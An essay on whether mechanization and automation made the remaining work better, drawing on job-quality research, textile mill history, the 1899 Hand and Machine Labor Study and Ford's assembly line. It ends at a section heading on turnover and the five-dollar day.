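# Did past automation make the remaining human work better?

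## The claim, and how to test whether work got better

Automation means that a machine or program does a task without a person performing it. Mechanization, its older form, is the use of powered machines for tasks that people once did by hand. Neither usually replaces everyone in a workplace at once. People go on doing whatever the machine does not do, and this remaining work may be better or worse than what they did before. Economists, sociologists and historians have studied this question in many trades, with conflicting results. Some politicians and magazine writers say with more certainty that machines took over the drudgery and people moved on to more interesting work.

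### The claim

In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, US Vice President J.D. Vance (2025) recalled that many people in the 1970s expected the automated teller machine (ATM) to replace bank tellers. Instead, he said, tellers became more productive, and the financial sector now employs more people in customer service than it did when the ATM arrived, "doing more interesting tasks" for more money. The fullest popular version of the claim is *How Work Got Good*, a 2019 essay in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*. Its thesis is that jobs have become safer, more interesting and more intense, partly because new jobs are better than the ones they replaced and partly because old jobs improved too.

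The argument that automation improves work starts with the tasks that make up a job, such as entering a payment or calming a customer. Routine tasks follow rules explicit enough to write into a machine or program, so they are the easiest to automate. They are often tedious too, so a new machine tends to take the dull parts of a job and leave those that need judgement or human contact. *How is new technology changing job design?*, an IZA World of Labor review of research for policymakers, gives the example of aircraft design engineers, who once calculated and drew complex blueprints by hand. Computers now do that, and the engineers spend more of their time on design. Work also improves overall if the occupations that grow are safer and more stimulating than the ones that shrink.

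The weakest part of the claim is the word "often". Employers automate what is cheap to automate, so a tedious task can stay with a person because no machine does it cheaply enough. IZA World of Labor describes jobs in which machines do nearly everything, managers make the decisions, and workers carry out a few repetitive steps that are still too costly to automate, with little to think about and little motivation. Machines can also take over the satisfying parts of a job. In *The real risk of AI* (2026), an interview in Engelsberg Ideas, the *Financial Times* columnist Sarah O'Connor talked about Petr, who translates subtitles from English into Czech. Petr finds satisfaction in jokes that resist translation, and has to judge when two characters would move from the formal "you" to the informal one. Translators like him feel they are losing those parts of the job. O'Connor still thinks automation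 can be right when it does away with dull jobs that treat people badly.

A second problem with Vance's remark is that "they" is ambiguous. It could mean the people who were tellers in the 1970s, the people who are tellers now, or everyone in financial customer service, and each reading raises a different question.

One version of the claim is that automation improves the same job. A World Economic Forum article (2017) predicted that automation would remove the parts of our jobs we dislike and make room for more meaningful work. To test this, a researcher compares a teller's week before and after the machine arrived, whether or not the same person is behind the counter.

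One test is whether the workers who held the job ended up in better work, which requires tracking people rather than job titles. The hard cases are displaced workers, whose jobs disappear because of a new technology. According to IZA World of Labor, they often struggle to find similar employment in other sectors, and older workers and those who cannot easily borrow have the most trouble. Optimists tend to skip this question. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once wrote that "nobody is looking back at the past, wishing they were a lamplighter", which the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective quoted with some scorn. Altman is probably right, but his remark doesn't address what happened to the lamplighters after they lost their jobs.

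The website HumanProgress argued in 2015 that the economy's mix of jobs had improved: technology had eliminated many difficult, tedious and dangerous jobs, and growth in caring, creative and knowledge-intensive work had more than made up for them. Average job quality can rise in this way, as some occupations grow and others shrink, even if no single job gets better. This is called a composition effect. Workers in the shrinking trades may gain nothing from it if younger people take the new jobs.

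### What makes a job good

Job quality is how good a job is for the person doing it. It includes pay, security, safety, hours, variety, meaning and how well the job uses the worker's skills, as well as autonomy and work intensity. Autonomy, called task discretion in British surveys, is how far workers decide what they do, how, in what order and how fast. Work intensity is the effort, speed and time pressure a job requires per hour.

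The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses a shorter list in *Job quality*. It chose its three dimensions because it can measure them objectively. Earnings quality combines the level of pay with its distribution across the workforce. Labour market security covers the risk of unemployment, how long it lasts and how much public insurance softens it. For the working environment, the OECD measures job strain, which, as VoxEU explains, occurs when high demands such as time pressure meet low resources such as a lack of autonomy or training. It is sensible not to count high demands alone as strain, since many people like demanding work that they control.

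That framework has no obvious place for meaning, which people do care about. *Good Jobs* (Cohen, 2020) opens with a worker, Nora Watson, who told the interviewer Studs Terkel that "jobs are not big enough for people" and that assembly-line workers were not the only ones with this complaint. *Shifting Visions of the Good Job* (Conversable Economist, 2019) points out that workers also differ in what they want. Some prefer flexible hours and others regular ones, and some like a straightforward job they can forget in the evening while others want improvisation and deadlines. Any single score for job quality therefore depends on someone's opinion about what should count.

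It is safer to keep the dimensions apart, because a machine can push them in opposite directions. Skill and pay are the best-known pair. Deskilling is a fall in the skill that work requires, within a job or because less skilled workers replace skilled ones, and some writers have held that managers use machines for exactly this purpose. Skill upgrading is the reverse, a rise in required skill within jobs or through the growth of skilled occupations. If a machine takes the easy half of a job, the rest demands more skill and fewer people can do it, which tends to raise pay. If it takes the hard half, newcomers can get in, perhaps on better wages than they had before, while the old hands lose their advantage. (The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson have built a model of expertise on this asymmetry.)

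Pay and pleasantness can also move in opposite directions. *The Changing (Dis-)Utility of Work* (Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl, 2018) notes that economists since Adam Smith have recognised that unpleasant jobs may pay more to compensate, so a job that becomes more pleasant may lose that extra pay. Autonomy can fall while skill rises, if a job needs more knowledge but software now sets the order of the work. Work can also become both more interesting and more exhausting, because dull tasks give workers a rest. Reason counts intensity as a gain, arguing that people like to lose themselves in big projects and that nobody forces intensity on those who don't. That may be true of a product designer, but a worker whose quota has just gone up would disagree.

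Economists' vocabulary can hide whether work got better, because "complementing" workers sounds like improving their jobs. In the standard distinction, which Susskind (2026) explains in *A World Without Work*, machines substitute for people when they displace them from tasks, and complement people when they raise the demand for their work at other tasks. That demand can rise even for work that people find miserable. Nazareno and Schiff (2021), in *The impact of automation and artificial intelligence on worker well-being*, listed five things that automation might change for people who keep their jobs, namely their freedom, sense of meaning, mental load, monitoring and security. They then compared answers from American workers in 402 occupations between 2002 and 2018. Workers in occupations at greater risk of automation reported less stress but worse health, and about the same or lower job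 satisfaction, so whether their jobs were better depends on the measure used.

### A clerk, a machine and four colleagues

Automation's effect on the quality of a job depends heavily on what happens after the machine arrives, as an invented example shows. A clerk spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week posting entries to a ledger, and rates that task 2 out of 10 for interest. Reconciling accounts takes 14 hours and gets a 5, and meeting clients takes 10 hours and gets an 8. The average rating, weighted by hours, is (16 × 2 + 14 × 5 + 10 × 8) ÷ 40 = 4.55.

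The firm then buys a machine that does all the posting, and something has to fill the 16 empty hours.

| What fills the time | Reconciling (5) | Clients (8) | Watching the machine (1) | Average interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both other tasks, in proportion | 23.3 hours | 16.7 hours | none | 6.25 |
| Reconciling only | 30 hours | 10 hours | none | 5.75 |
| Watching the machine | 14 hours | 10 hours | 16 hours | 4.15 |

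In the last row, the clerk has lost the least interesting task but is still worse off, because minding the machine is duller than posting was. The effect on skill also depends on what fills the freed time, since more reconciling probably means skill upgrading and more watching means deskilling. The result depends on which task is automated, too. If the machine had taken over the client meetings, and posting and reconciling had expanded to fill the week, the average would have dropped to 3.4. Translators complain of roughly this kind of change. The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of automation because it assumes that the seventeenth hour with clients is as interesting as the tenth.

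Five such clerks together spent 80 hours a week posting, and their other 120 hours amount to three full-time jobs. If the volume of business stays the same, the firm can keep three clerks, who now rate their work 6.25, and let two go. Suppose those two end up in work they would rate 2. The average for the five people is then (3 × 6.25 + 2 × 2) ÷ 5 = 4.55, the same as before, because the group has exchanged 80 hours of posting rated 2 for 80 hours of other work rated 2. The group gains only if the displaced workers find work better than the task the machine removed.

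That is a low threshold, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that the people who left are better off. If the two find work they rate 3, well below the 4.55 they had before, the average for the five still rises to 4.95 because the three who stayed gain more than the two lose.

Whether anyone has to leave depends on how much customers buy. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that a technology's effect on the need for workers is a property of the economy, since people may buy so much more of a cheaper product that making it takes more labour than before. In this office, business would have to grow by two thirds for reconciling and client work to fill all five clerks' weeks. All five would then be at 6.25, and the optimistic claim would be true for each of them.

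### What researchers would find in that office

If several researchers studied the office after the two clerks left, each using a different method, they would reach different answers.

One researcher does a case study, watching the work and interviewing people at a single workplace. This is the best way to learn what filled the 16 hours, who decided it and whether the pace changed. The researcher would report that interest rose by 1.70, from 4.55 to 6.25. The study would miss the two people who left unless someone tracked them down, and its findings may not apply to another office, which may have assigned its clerks to watch the machine.

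Another uses occupational statistics, giving each kind of job a score and counting how many people hold it. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl did this for the United States, using surveys from 2010, 2012 and 2013 in which workers rated from 0 to 6 how happy, sad, stressed, tired or in pain they felt on the job and how meaningful they found it. They calculated average ratings for 12 broad groups of occupations, then estimated what the average worker would feel if the mix of occupations were that of 1950 or any later census. By this measure, the shift in occupations since 1950 reduced pain and tiredness but increased stress. Women moved towards happier and more meaningful work, and men moved away from it. For the workforce as a whole, each change is within a fifth of a point on the scale. Machines are also only one reason why occupations grow or shrink.

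This measures only the composition effect, because the method assumes, as Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl state openly, that an occupation feels the same today as it did in the past. In the example of the five clerks, a recent survey scores clerks at 6.25, so the researcher assigns that score to all five for the period before the machine. Afterwards their average is 4.55, which gives a loss of 1.70 even though the group's actual average did not change. Using scores from before the machine would reduce the loss to 1.02, because the two who left would then have left a job scored 4.55 instead of 6.25.

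A worker survey is the only one of these methods that yields workers' feelings and opinions for a whole country, but it misses anyone who no longer has a job. If the two displaced clerks stop working altogether, a survey of people in work will show average interest jumping to 6.25. Many surveys also question different people each time, so they cannot trace anyone from an old job to a new one, and they don't always record whether a machine arrived. Nazareno and Schiff had to rely on forecasts of how easily computers could take over each occupation, so their results show how workers in exposed occupations fare, but not whether automation was the reason.

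To find out whether a machine caused a change, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event brings the machine to some workplaces but not to others that are otherwise alike. If the manufacturer could deliver to only half the towns in the first year, for example, the difference between the two halves is a fair estimate of the machine's effect. Even so, a researcher who compares the clerks still employed in each town will find a gain of 1.70, while one who traces everyone employed there before the delivery will find none. The comparison can also mislead if offices with machines take customers from offices without them, because clerks then lose their jobs in the towns meant to show what would have happened without the machine.

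## Textile mills and powered factories, 1760 to 1910

Around 1770 spinning probably employed more people in Britain than any other work outside farming, and almost all the spinners were women and girls who worked at home. A spinner drew out a loose rope of cleaned fibre with her fingers, let a turning spindle twist it into yarn, wound the yarn on and started again. Three inventions of the 1760s and 1770s mechanised most of this work. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny drove many spindles from one hand-turned wheel. Richard Arkwright's water frame drew out the fibre between rollers and soon ran on water power. Samuel Crompton's mule combined the two and made finer yarn. The change looks like good evidence that automation improved the remaining work, since few jobs were more monotonous than hand spinning and the mills paid more.

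### Spinning before and after the mill

The economic historian Benjamin Schneider (2025) drew up a set of Historical Job Quality Indicators in *Job Quality in History* to compare the two kinds of work. Nobody surveyed workers at the time, so Schneider inferred what mattered to them from what they struck over, petitioned about, quit over or wanted extra pay to put up with. He identified eight dimensions: pay, hours, stability of earnings, accident risk, disease risk, autonomy, intensity and repetitiveness. Pay is weekly earnings divided by the weekly cost of a basket of basic goods, so a ratio of 1 means that a worker could just afford the basket. The basket costs 15 percent less for a woman than for a man, and 40 percent less for a child. Hours are those people worked, which could be fewer than the mill scheduled.

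The other six dimensions have no ready-made numbers, so Schneider read mill rule books, records of fines, parliamentary evidence, doctors' accounts and workers' memoirs, and scored each job from 1 to 5 against a written rubric, where 5 is always best for the worker. For autonomy, a 5 means full discretion over how to organise the work and where and when to do it, and a 1 means a supervisor decides the order and manner of every action. Schneider doesn't combine the eight dimensions into a single score.

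Pay and hours for the mills come from more than 4,000 observations in manuscript account books. The table uses figures from an earlier version of the study, *Good Jobs and Bad Jobs in History* (Schneider 2023). Schneider warns in *Current Working Papers* that the codebook changed before publication, so a one-point gap may not mean much.

| | Hand spinner, 1770 | Frame tender, 1830 | Little piecer, 1830 | Mule spinner, 1830 |
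|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay ÷ cost of basket | 1.13 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 9.86 |
| Hours per week | 48 | 69 | 69 | 66 |
| Stability of earnings | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety from accidents | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Safety from disease | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Intensity (5 = least tiring) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Repetitiveness (5 = most varied) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A frame tender, usually a woman or a child, watched a water frame or a similar later machine, joined broken threads and cleaned around the spindles. A little piecer was a child who did similar chores on a spinning mule. The mule spinner, usually a man, ran the machine.

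The frame tender's weekly pay bought three times as much as the hand spinner's, but she worked 44 percent longer, so an hour's pay bought about twice as much. Her earnings were also steadier. In every other respect she was worse off or no better off, including tedium, where the optimistic claim should be strongest. The machine took over drawing and twisting, which were tedious, and left her with joining broken threads, which was just as tedious.

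Autonomy declined the most. A hand spinner could stop to cook or mind a child, and the merchant who supplied her fibre could punish her only by cutting her pay or sending no more work. The mill owners Jedediah and William Strutt fined workers for "being saucy" and for calling through the window to people in the street. Mills also brought new dangers. Machinery caught hands and hair, and cotton dust damaged the lungs. By one estimate, 1 to 2.5 percent of workers in Stockport and Manchester needed medical attention for an injury each year in the 1830s and 1840s. Children who joined broken threads on spinning mules reported walking up to 20 miles a day, though a lower estimate is 10.

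Many of the stories of exhaustion and beatings come from an 1832 parliamentary inquiry whose chairman, Michael Sadler, was campaigning for shorter hours, so they probably over-represent the worst mills. The evidence of fines is more reliable because it comes from the mills' own papers.

The gain in pay is less certain than it looks, because it depends on what hand spinners had earned. Schneider uses about 4 pence a day, from records of actual payments. The economic historian Robert Allen once estimated 12 pence for the 1770s, and argued that the recorded payments look low because the women were working part-time. At 12 pence a day, six days a week, a hand spinner in 1770 would have had a pay ratio of about 3.3, nearly the same as the frame tender's 60 years later. The mill would then have given her longer hours and less freedom with almost no increase in that ratio. Allen left the 12-pence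 figure out of a later reply, and Schneider responds to the part-time argument that poor women on piece rates had every reason to work full days when there was yarn to spin. That is plausible, but there is no direct record of their hours, and the 48 in the table is an estimate.

The mills had some good jobs, and men took them. The mule spinner set the pace, looked after the machine, and hired, paid and disciplined his own piecers. Every 20 or 30 seconds he had to push back a carriage that could weigh nearly 1,400 pounds, but he earned about three times as much as a frame tender in real terms and had as much autonomy as a woman spinning at home. The child on the same machine scored 1 for autonomy. Overseers also did well, with more varied work than anyone on the machines. A single average for "factory spinning" would hide these differences.

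For a short time, before the mills undercut it, spinning on a small jenny was also a good mechanized job for people who worked at home. Small jennies ran on muscle power and fitted into a cottage, so spinners kept their autonomy, and Schneider found no evidence of accidents or disease among them. Witnesses told Parliament that the operator of a 24-spindle jenny earned 8 or 9 shillings a week in 1764, and 4 to 6 shillings by 1780, when there were more jennies and the first mills were competing. The witnesses may have exaggerated, but the jenny does show that a machine could raise pay without a boss, set hours or fines.

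### The women who lost their spinning

Most hand spinners never got a mill job. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that spinning employed about 8 percent of the British population around 1770, or some 700,000 people. In the 1851 census, the factory jobs that had replaced hand spinning employed less than 1 percent, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, and people bought far more yarn, but not enough to keep the old workforce employed.

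There are no unemployment figures for the period, so Schneider compared what observers wrote about the same places at different dates. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and noted what work women had. In 1834 the commissioners investigating the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, asked parishes a similar question. Young and his correspondents had found work for women in every place that appears in both sources. They reported spinning in more than 40 percent of these places, and little or irregular work in only one. By the 1830s none of the same places reported spinning, half reported only little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth called the work seasonal. Of all 1,563 parishes that replied in 1834, 14 percent had no work for women.

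Parish officials who had to pay for poor relief may have had reason to exaggerate the hardship, and farming had also changed by the 1830s, so machines don't explain every case of a woman without work. But a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Some scholars have argued that women left paid work because they preferred to be at home, but that fits poorly with replies that describe a lack of work.

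The clerks in the earlier example gained as a group only if those who left found something better than the task the machine had taken over. Spinning was dull and badly paid, but a woman could do it between harvests and around her children, and many had nothing to replace it.

The work also changed for women who kept spinning by hand as the machines spread. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, includes a report from Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire, where machines displaced the less skilled spinners and buyers began to want finer thread. Merchants paid by the pound, and a pound of fine thread is longer than a pound of coarse, so the remaining spinners did more work for the same pay. In this case, mechanization made the remaining work more skilled and more intense without raising the spinners' pay.

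Weavers fared better at first. *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) describes how the spinning mills of the 1780s produced so much yarn that demand for hand-loom weavers soared. Then power looms spread, the price of cloth fell, and the weavers' golden age ended in poverty and unemployment. A study of weavers that stopped in 1800 would have found that mechanization was very good for them.

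In the 1770s, spinners and their families destroyed spinning machines because they feared for their livelihoods, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines. Later machine-breakers often had a different complaint. Many of the Nottinghamshire knitters who called themselves Luddites still had work and were protesting against how it had changed. When they began smashing stocking frames in 1811, the frame was more than 200 years old, so its novelty was probably not their complaint. They targeted employers who cut rates, hired workers without an apprenticeship or made cheap stockings from wide cloth, and often left other frames alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". In a 2025 paper on meaningful work, Schneider similarly treats strikes as evidence that workers valued their autonomy.

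### Three kinds of American mill

If machines determined how good a job was, mills with similar machines would have offered similar jobs. *Living Standards and Development Paths* (Schneider, 2025) tests this by comparing three groups of American textile mills between 1790 and 1840, using the same eight dimensions and more than 2,000 wage observations.

Samuel Slater, who had learned the business in one of the Strutts' mills, built small mills in and around Rhode Island and hired whole families. The women and children worked in the mill, the men worked on the land, and parents kept discipline in place of overseers. The investors behind the large mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, recruited single young women from New England farms. They paid more than other employers of women in the region, both to avoid the misery and class politics of British factory towns and to attract women who could go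 home if they disliked the place. The mills around Philadelphia were smaller and went out of business more often. They employed British immigrants and poor families, including children as young as seven, and competition pushed their owners to hold down wages.

In 1840 a frame tender in Lowell earned 45 cents a day and one near Philadelphia earned 26 cents. Prices were about 30 percent higher in Massachusetts, so the Lowell woman's weekly pay bought only a third more. She also worked 65 hours a week, compared with 62.5 near Philadelphia. Schneider scores Lowell a point better on both stability and intensity. In Lowell's early years each woman tended 128 spindles at a modest pace, with time for a short conversation and sometimes a rest.

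The three systems are alike on the other dimensions. Frame tenders in all of them score 1 for autonomy and 1 for repetitiveness, and they faced the same risks of accident and lung disease. Owners could choose pay, security and pace, and they chose differently, but none of them made tending a frame interesting. Lowell's advantages also came with a kind of control that the indicators omit because they cover only conditions inside the mill. The companies made workers live in approved boarding houses and go to church every week, and they blacklisted women who petitioned for factory regulation.

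In the 1840s the Lowell companies ended the easy pace of earlier years by running the machines faster and giving each woman more of them to tend. Schneider gives Lowell a better score for intensity, but only for the years before these changes.

### The Hand and Machine Labor Study

Spinning was an unusual trade because its hand workers were numerous, female and poorly paid. The best evidence for a wider range of products comes from an inquiry the US Congress ordered in 1894, in which the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, compared the productivity of hand and machine labour. Wright's agents chose several hundred narrowly defined products, went to modern factories, and recorded every operation in order, with the worker's job title and the time it took. Then they looked for people who made the same products by hand. For about a quarter of the products, they found a rural shop still doing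 so. For most of the rest, they found people who had once worked by the old methods, in one case as early as 1813.

Wright published the results in 1899 as the *Hand and Machine Labor Study*, almost 1,600 pages on 672 products. Product number 71 was 100 pairs of men's medium-grade calf lace shoes with single soles and soft box toes. A single shoemaker did every step by the hand method, while each factory worker did a small part. Wright's staff linked the steps that matched. For example, cutting out the sock linings was the shoemaker's fifth operation and the factory's sixth. No other nineteenth-century source allows so close a comparison of the same task before and after mechanization.

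In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode used the tables to compare 4,398 matched operations from 550 products. They sorted the job titles into four groups: white-collar workers, skilled craft workers, semi-skilled operatives and common labourers. In the average operation, the first two groups put in about 44 percent of the working time by the hand method and about 13 percent in the factory. Giving more weight to longer operations makes the fall smaller, from 37 to 16 percent. They counted an operation as deskilled if operatives and labourers did a larger share of it in the factory than by hand, which was true of 35.7 percent of operations. In most of those, a skilled worker had done the whole operation by hand and a less skilled one did all of it in the factory.

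The agents sought out the most advanced factories, so these figures probably overstate deskilling in American manufacturing as a whole. They also understate the loss to workers who had once done the entire job. The average worker in a hand shop carried out 49 percent of the operations on a product, compared with 9 percent for the average factory worker.

The steam engine can't explain all of the decline in skilled work, because the decline also occurred in operations that used no power. About 55 percent of the factory operations used power. The skilled share of the work fell from 44 percent to 8 percent in those operations and from 43 percent to 18 percent in the rest.

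That comparison may mislead, because owners put engines where they were profitable, and those operations may have differed in other ways. Atack and colleagues needed what economists call an instrument, something that affected whether an operation got power but that no owner had chosen. They used the verb in the description of the hand operation. Machines of the 1890s could cut, sew and stitch but could not oversee or mark, whatever a particular owner decided. A team member who knew the history of technology sorted the verbs into those two groups without looking at the study itself. Operations with a suitable verb were about 31 percentage points more likely to use power in the factory. The team then compared deskilling in these operations with deskilling in other operations on the same product, and scaled up the difference to allow for suitable operations that never got an engine.

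By this method, power made an operation 10.1 percentage points more likely to be deskilled. Since 55.3 percent of operations used power, it accounts for 0.101 × 0.553, or 5.6 of the 35.7 percentage points of deskilling, which is about 16 percent. The margin of error runs from roughly 4 to 27 percent, so even at the top of the range, most of the deskilling had other causes.

The verbs are an imperfect filter. Overseeing takes judgement in any workshop, and a manager could give cutting to a novice with or without an engine, so the method may attribute some deskilling to power when it came from the nature of the work. In that case 16 percent is too high. It could also be too low, because the method compares operations on the same product. It therefore measures an engine's effect on one step and leaves out power's effects on the factory as a whole, such as making it worth building on that scale.

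When Atack and colleagues added the size of production runs and the division of labour to the analysis, the division of labour accounted for about 46 percent of the deskilling and larger runs for another 17 percent. Power's share fell to 8 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They had no instrumental variable for the division of labour and do not claim to have shown that it caused the deskilling. That is still a reasonable reading, because owners had been splitting up work well before steam power was widespread, as better transport gave them more customers. A shoemaker could have gone from making whole shoes to cutting linings all day in a factory with no engine.

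### What a job title leaves out

These findings rest on job titles. The most common title in the study was "machine hand", which the census scheme used by Atack and colleagues classes as semi-skilled. Alba Edwards, the census official who devised the original categories, reserved "skilled" for manual work that needed a long training or apprenticeship, judgement and dexterity. Helpers and apprentices counted as semi-skilled, even though apprentices were learning a craft. Part of the fall from 44 to 13 percent therefore comes from the labels, because workers who ran machines were classed below craftsmen however long it took to run the machines well.

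Some machines took months to learn. At Lowell, Schneider found, a new worker spent two or three months as a "sparehand", paired with an experienced woman who taught her to manage a set of spinning frames or a pair of looms. In *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* (2011), the economist James Bessen used records of individual weavers to study how power looms affected skill in the nineteenth century. The looms took over some of the weaver's tasks and made the skills for those tasks useless. The remaining tasks required substantial learning on the job, and skill at them became more valuable as inventors automated more of the process.

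An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose a loom needs a weaver's attention for ten minutes in every hour if she is slow and five if she is quick. On a hand loom, she also does the weaving, so the quick worker has 55 minutes to weave instead of 50 and makes 10 percent more cloth. Power looms weave by themselves in between, so the slow worker can look after at most six and the quick worker twelve, and the quick worker makes more than twice as much cloth. Only the skill of restarting a loom has changed in value, and an owner now has good reason to keep the people who have it.

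*Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (Katz and Margo, 2014) takes a middle view, that operatives learned their work much faster than craft apprentices did but still learned a considerable amount. That seems right, and it means that Atack and colleagues measured the loss of craft breadth well but the skill of machine work poorly. Bessen's weavers are still not an example of better work. Their wages did eventually rise, but they gained skill by minding more looms, which left them less time to sit down.

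### Factories and the rest of the economy

The matched operations also leave out work that was new in the factory, because it had no hand version to match. Someone had to design, install and maintain the machines, and the larger firms needed managers and bookkeepers. Katz and Margo cite a sewing-machine factory with 57 workers, where three machinists made dies and kept the machinery in order. They earned $2.50 a day and were among the better-paid workers there.

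Using census records from 1850 to 1910, Katz and Margo found that the share of craft workers in manufacturing fell, while the shares of white-collar staff and lower-skilled operatives grew. In the economy as a whole, the share of low-skill jobs fell, the share of middle-skill jobs held steady, and the share of professional, technical and managerial jobs rose. The patterns differ because factories were only part of the economy. In the national totals, many of the new operatives replaced farm labourers, who also count as low-skill, and growing services added white-collar work.

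This is a composition effect, and it's the best evidence from the period for the optimistic claim. But it depends on ranking farm labourers below machine hands, which is debatable because farm labourers could be skilled at ploughing, mowing and handling horses. The census shares also don't show what happened to the craft workers. White-collar pay rose modestly relative to that of common labourers between 1820 and 1880, even as the number of white-collar workers grew, which supports the idea that employers wanted more skill.

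Katz and Margo also checked the role of steam with a different source, the manufacturing censuses of 1850 to 1880. Factories with steam power employed more unskilled workers, but the link mostly disappeared once they compared factories of similar size. That agrees with the shoe factories and the other products in Wright's study, and it makes it harder to dismiss the 16 percent as a quirk of the verbs. (Most economic historians think the relationship between machinery and skill changed with electric power, from about 1890.)

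Steam power also deskilled some work at sea, but it created a new skilled trade. The economists Aimee Chin, Chinhui Juhn and Peter Thompson (2006) studied the wages of merchant seamen between 1891 and 1912, when steamships were replacing sailing ships. Able seamen, who knew ropes, sails and rigging, were in effect craftsmen, and on steamers unskilled engine-room hands took much of their place. Firemen did not have to go aloft in gales, but they spent their watches shovelling coal in the heat below deck. Steamers also needed engineers, a highly paid occupation that did not exist on sailing ships. Chin and colleagues estimated that a complete switch from sail to steam would raise the ratio of high to low wages at sea by about 40 percent, mostly because of the engineers. Able seamen and mates on steamers earned more than those on sailing ships.

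## Electric motors, assembly lines and automatic plants, 1890 to 1973

For most of the nineteenth century, American manufacturers who invested in machinery usually needed fewer craftsmen and more unskilled workers. Around 1890 this changed, and those who bought new machinery began to need more skilled and educated workers instead. The change seems to support the claim that machines leave people the better work, but the same decades also produced the moving assembly line, which did the most to damage the reputation of factory work.

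### Why machinery began to go with skill

The standard explanation comes from Goldin and Katz (1998), *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, which divides manufacturing into two kinds of work. Skilled mechanics install and maintain machines, and less skilled workers use them to make the product. Every machine needs some of a mechanic's time, so the balance between skilled and less skilled work depends on how many less skilled workers each machine needs. Nineteenth-century factories needed many. Continuous-process plants, which spread from the 1890s, needed few, because raw material went in at one end and soap, flour, paper or cigarettes came out at the other.

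Suppose a factory has 40 machines, 4 mechanics and 80 machine hands, while a continuous-process plant has the same number of machines and mechanics but only 10 attendants. The skilled share of the workforce is 5 percent in the factory and 29 percent in the plant, though the mechanics do the same work in both. The difference is a composition effect, due entirely to having 10 attendants instead of 80 machine hands.

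Electricity had a similar effect. A steam engine had driven all of a factory's machines through shafts and belts, whereas an electric motor could drive a single machine. Motors also powered cranes and conveyors, which replaced labourers who had hauled materials by hand. The faster machines needed more mechanics. According to Benetti (2026), electrification also made workers' tasks less dependent on one another.

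The 1940 census was the first national one to ask about schooling, so Goldin and Katz used it to see which industries employed educated manual workers. Among young men in blue-collar manufacturing jobs, 43 percent of those in oil refining had finished high school, compared with 11 percent in cotton mills and 14 percent in sawmills. The industries with more educated workers had generally used more capital per worker, and more purchased electricity, between 1909 and 1929. The ranking hardly changes after adjusting for age, state and city living. This evidence is indirect, because a diploma doesn't show that the job used what the man had learned. More than 10 percent of the labour force was unemployed in 1940, so some employers may have been able to ask for diplomas that the work didn't require.

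*People and Machines* (Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada, 2019) has a better test, based on immigrants' tendency to settle near others from the same country. Each wave of arrivals therefore changed workers' literacy rates much more in some counties than in others. When illiterate workers arrive, manufacturers should invest more in machines if these are used with unskilled labour and less if they replace it. American manufacturers responded to such arrivals by investing more between 1860 and 1880 and less after about 1890. This flexibility helped the newcomers. In simulations, illiterate immigrants who came after 1897 had to accept a fall in relative wages of at most 7 percent to find factory work, whereas with the older technology the fall could have been 35 percent.

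Deskilling nevertheless continued on the factory floor after 1890, and the upgrading took place mostly in the office. Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, scored occupations by the tasks they involved and measured how demand for those tasks changed as factories electrified. Electrification raised the demand for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills relative to manual skills. It reduced the demand for jobs that relied on dexterity, which were in the middle of the skill range. In Illinois, for example, the average manufacturing worker had a craftsman's level of skill in 1880 and an operative's by 1940, according to Gray's slides on the same research, *Taking Technology to Task* (2012).

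Gray took the scores from a government dictionary of occupations published in 1949, so they do not capture changes within a job that kept its title. The evidence on pay is more favourable. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified paid higher average wages, although skilled workers gained more than others and labour's share of income fell.

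### How the assembly line worked

In 1908 the Ford Motor Company had 450 employees and built 10,607 cars. It bought parts from outside machine shops, and because the parts did not quite fit, skilled mechanics had to shape and adjust them. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) describes how the company got rid of this work. It settled on one model, the Model T, and required parts precise enough to need no fitting. It bought machine tools that did only one operation, brought the work to the workers and gave each worker a smaller piece of it. By 1913 it had 14,000 workers. Most jobs took five to ten minutes to master, according to a Yale engineering student who later spent a summer there.

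Ford's first moving line, started in April 1913, made the flywheel magneto, part of the car's electrical system. Until then, one worker had put together a whole magneto in about 20 minutes. Ford's engineers split the job into 29 steps, as *The Moving Assembly Line Debuted at the Highland Park Plant* explains, and each worker added one part and pushed the flywheel along to the next. The time fell to 13 minutes. It fell to five after the engineers raised the line, moved the magnetos by chain and cut the crew to 14.

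The five minutes must be the labour in each magneto. Assembly Magazine gives a daily output of 1,335, and 14 people in an eight-hour day work 6,720 minutes, or about five minutes per magneto. Some accounts, including *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021) from The Henry Ford museum, treat the five minutes as the interval between finished magnetos, but at that output one came off the line about every 22 seconds. Someone who had repeated a job every 20 minutes now repeated a small part of it roughly 1,300 times a day.

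In October 1913 the engineers tried the same method on the whole car. A rope and windlass dragged a chassis along 150 feet of floor, past 140 assemblers and their parts. Chains later replaced the rope and, according to The Henry Ford, regulated the speed of work. By early 1914 the labour needed to assemble a car had fallen from 12½ hours to 93 minutes. According to The Henry Ford's *Ford Model T Chassis on Assembly Line at the Highland Park Plant*, by April three lines could put together more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours, which gave each assembler about 72 seconds per chassis. Putting a motor on each machine had made workers less dependent on one another, but the chain made them more dependent again, because a slow worker held up everyone further down the line.

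### Turnover and the five-dollar day

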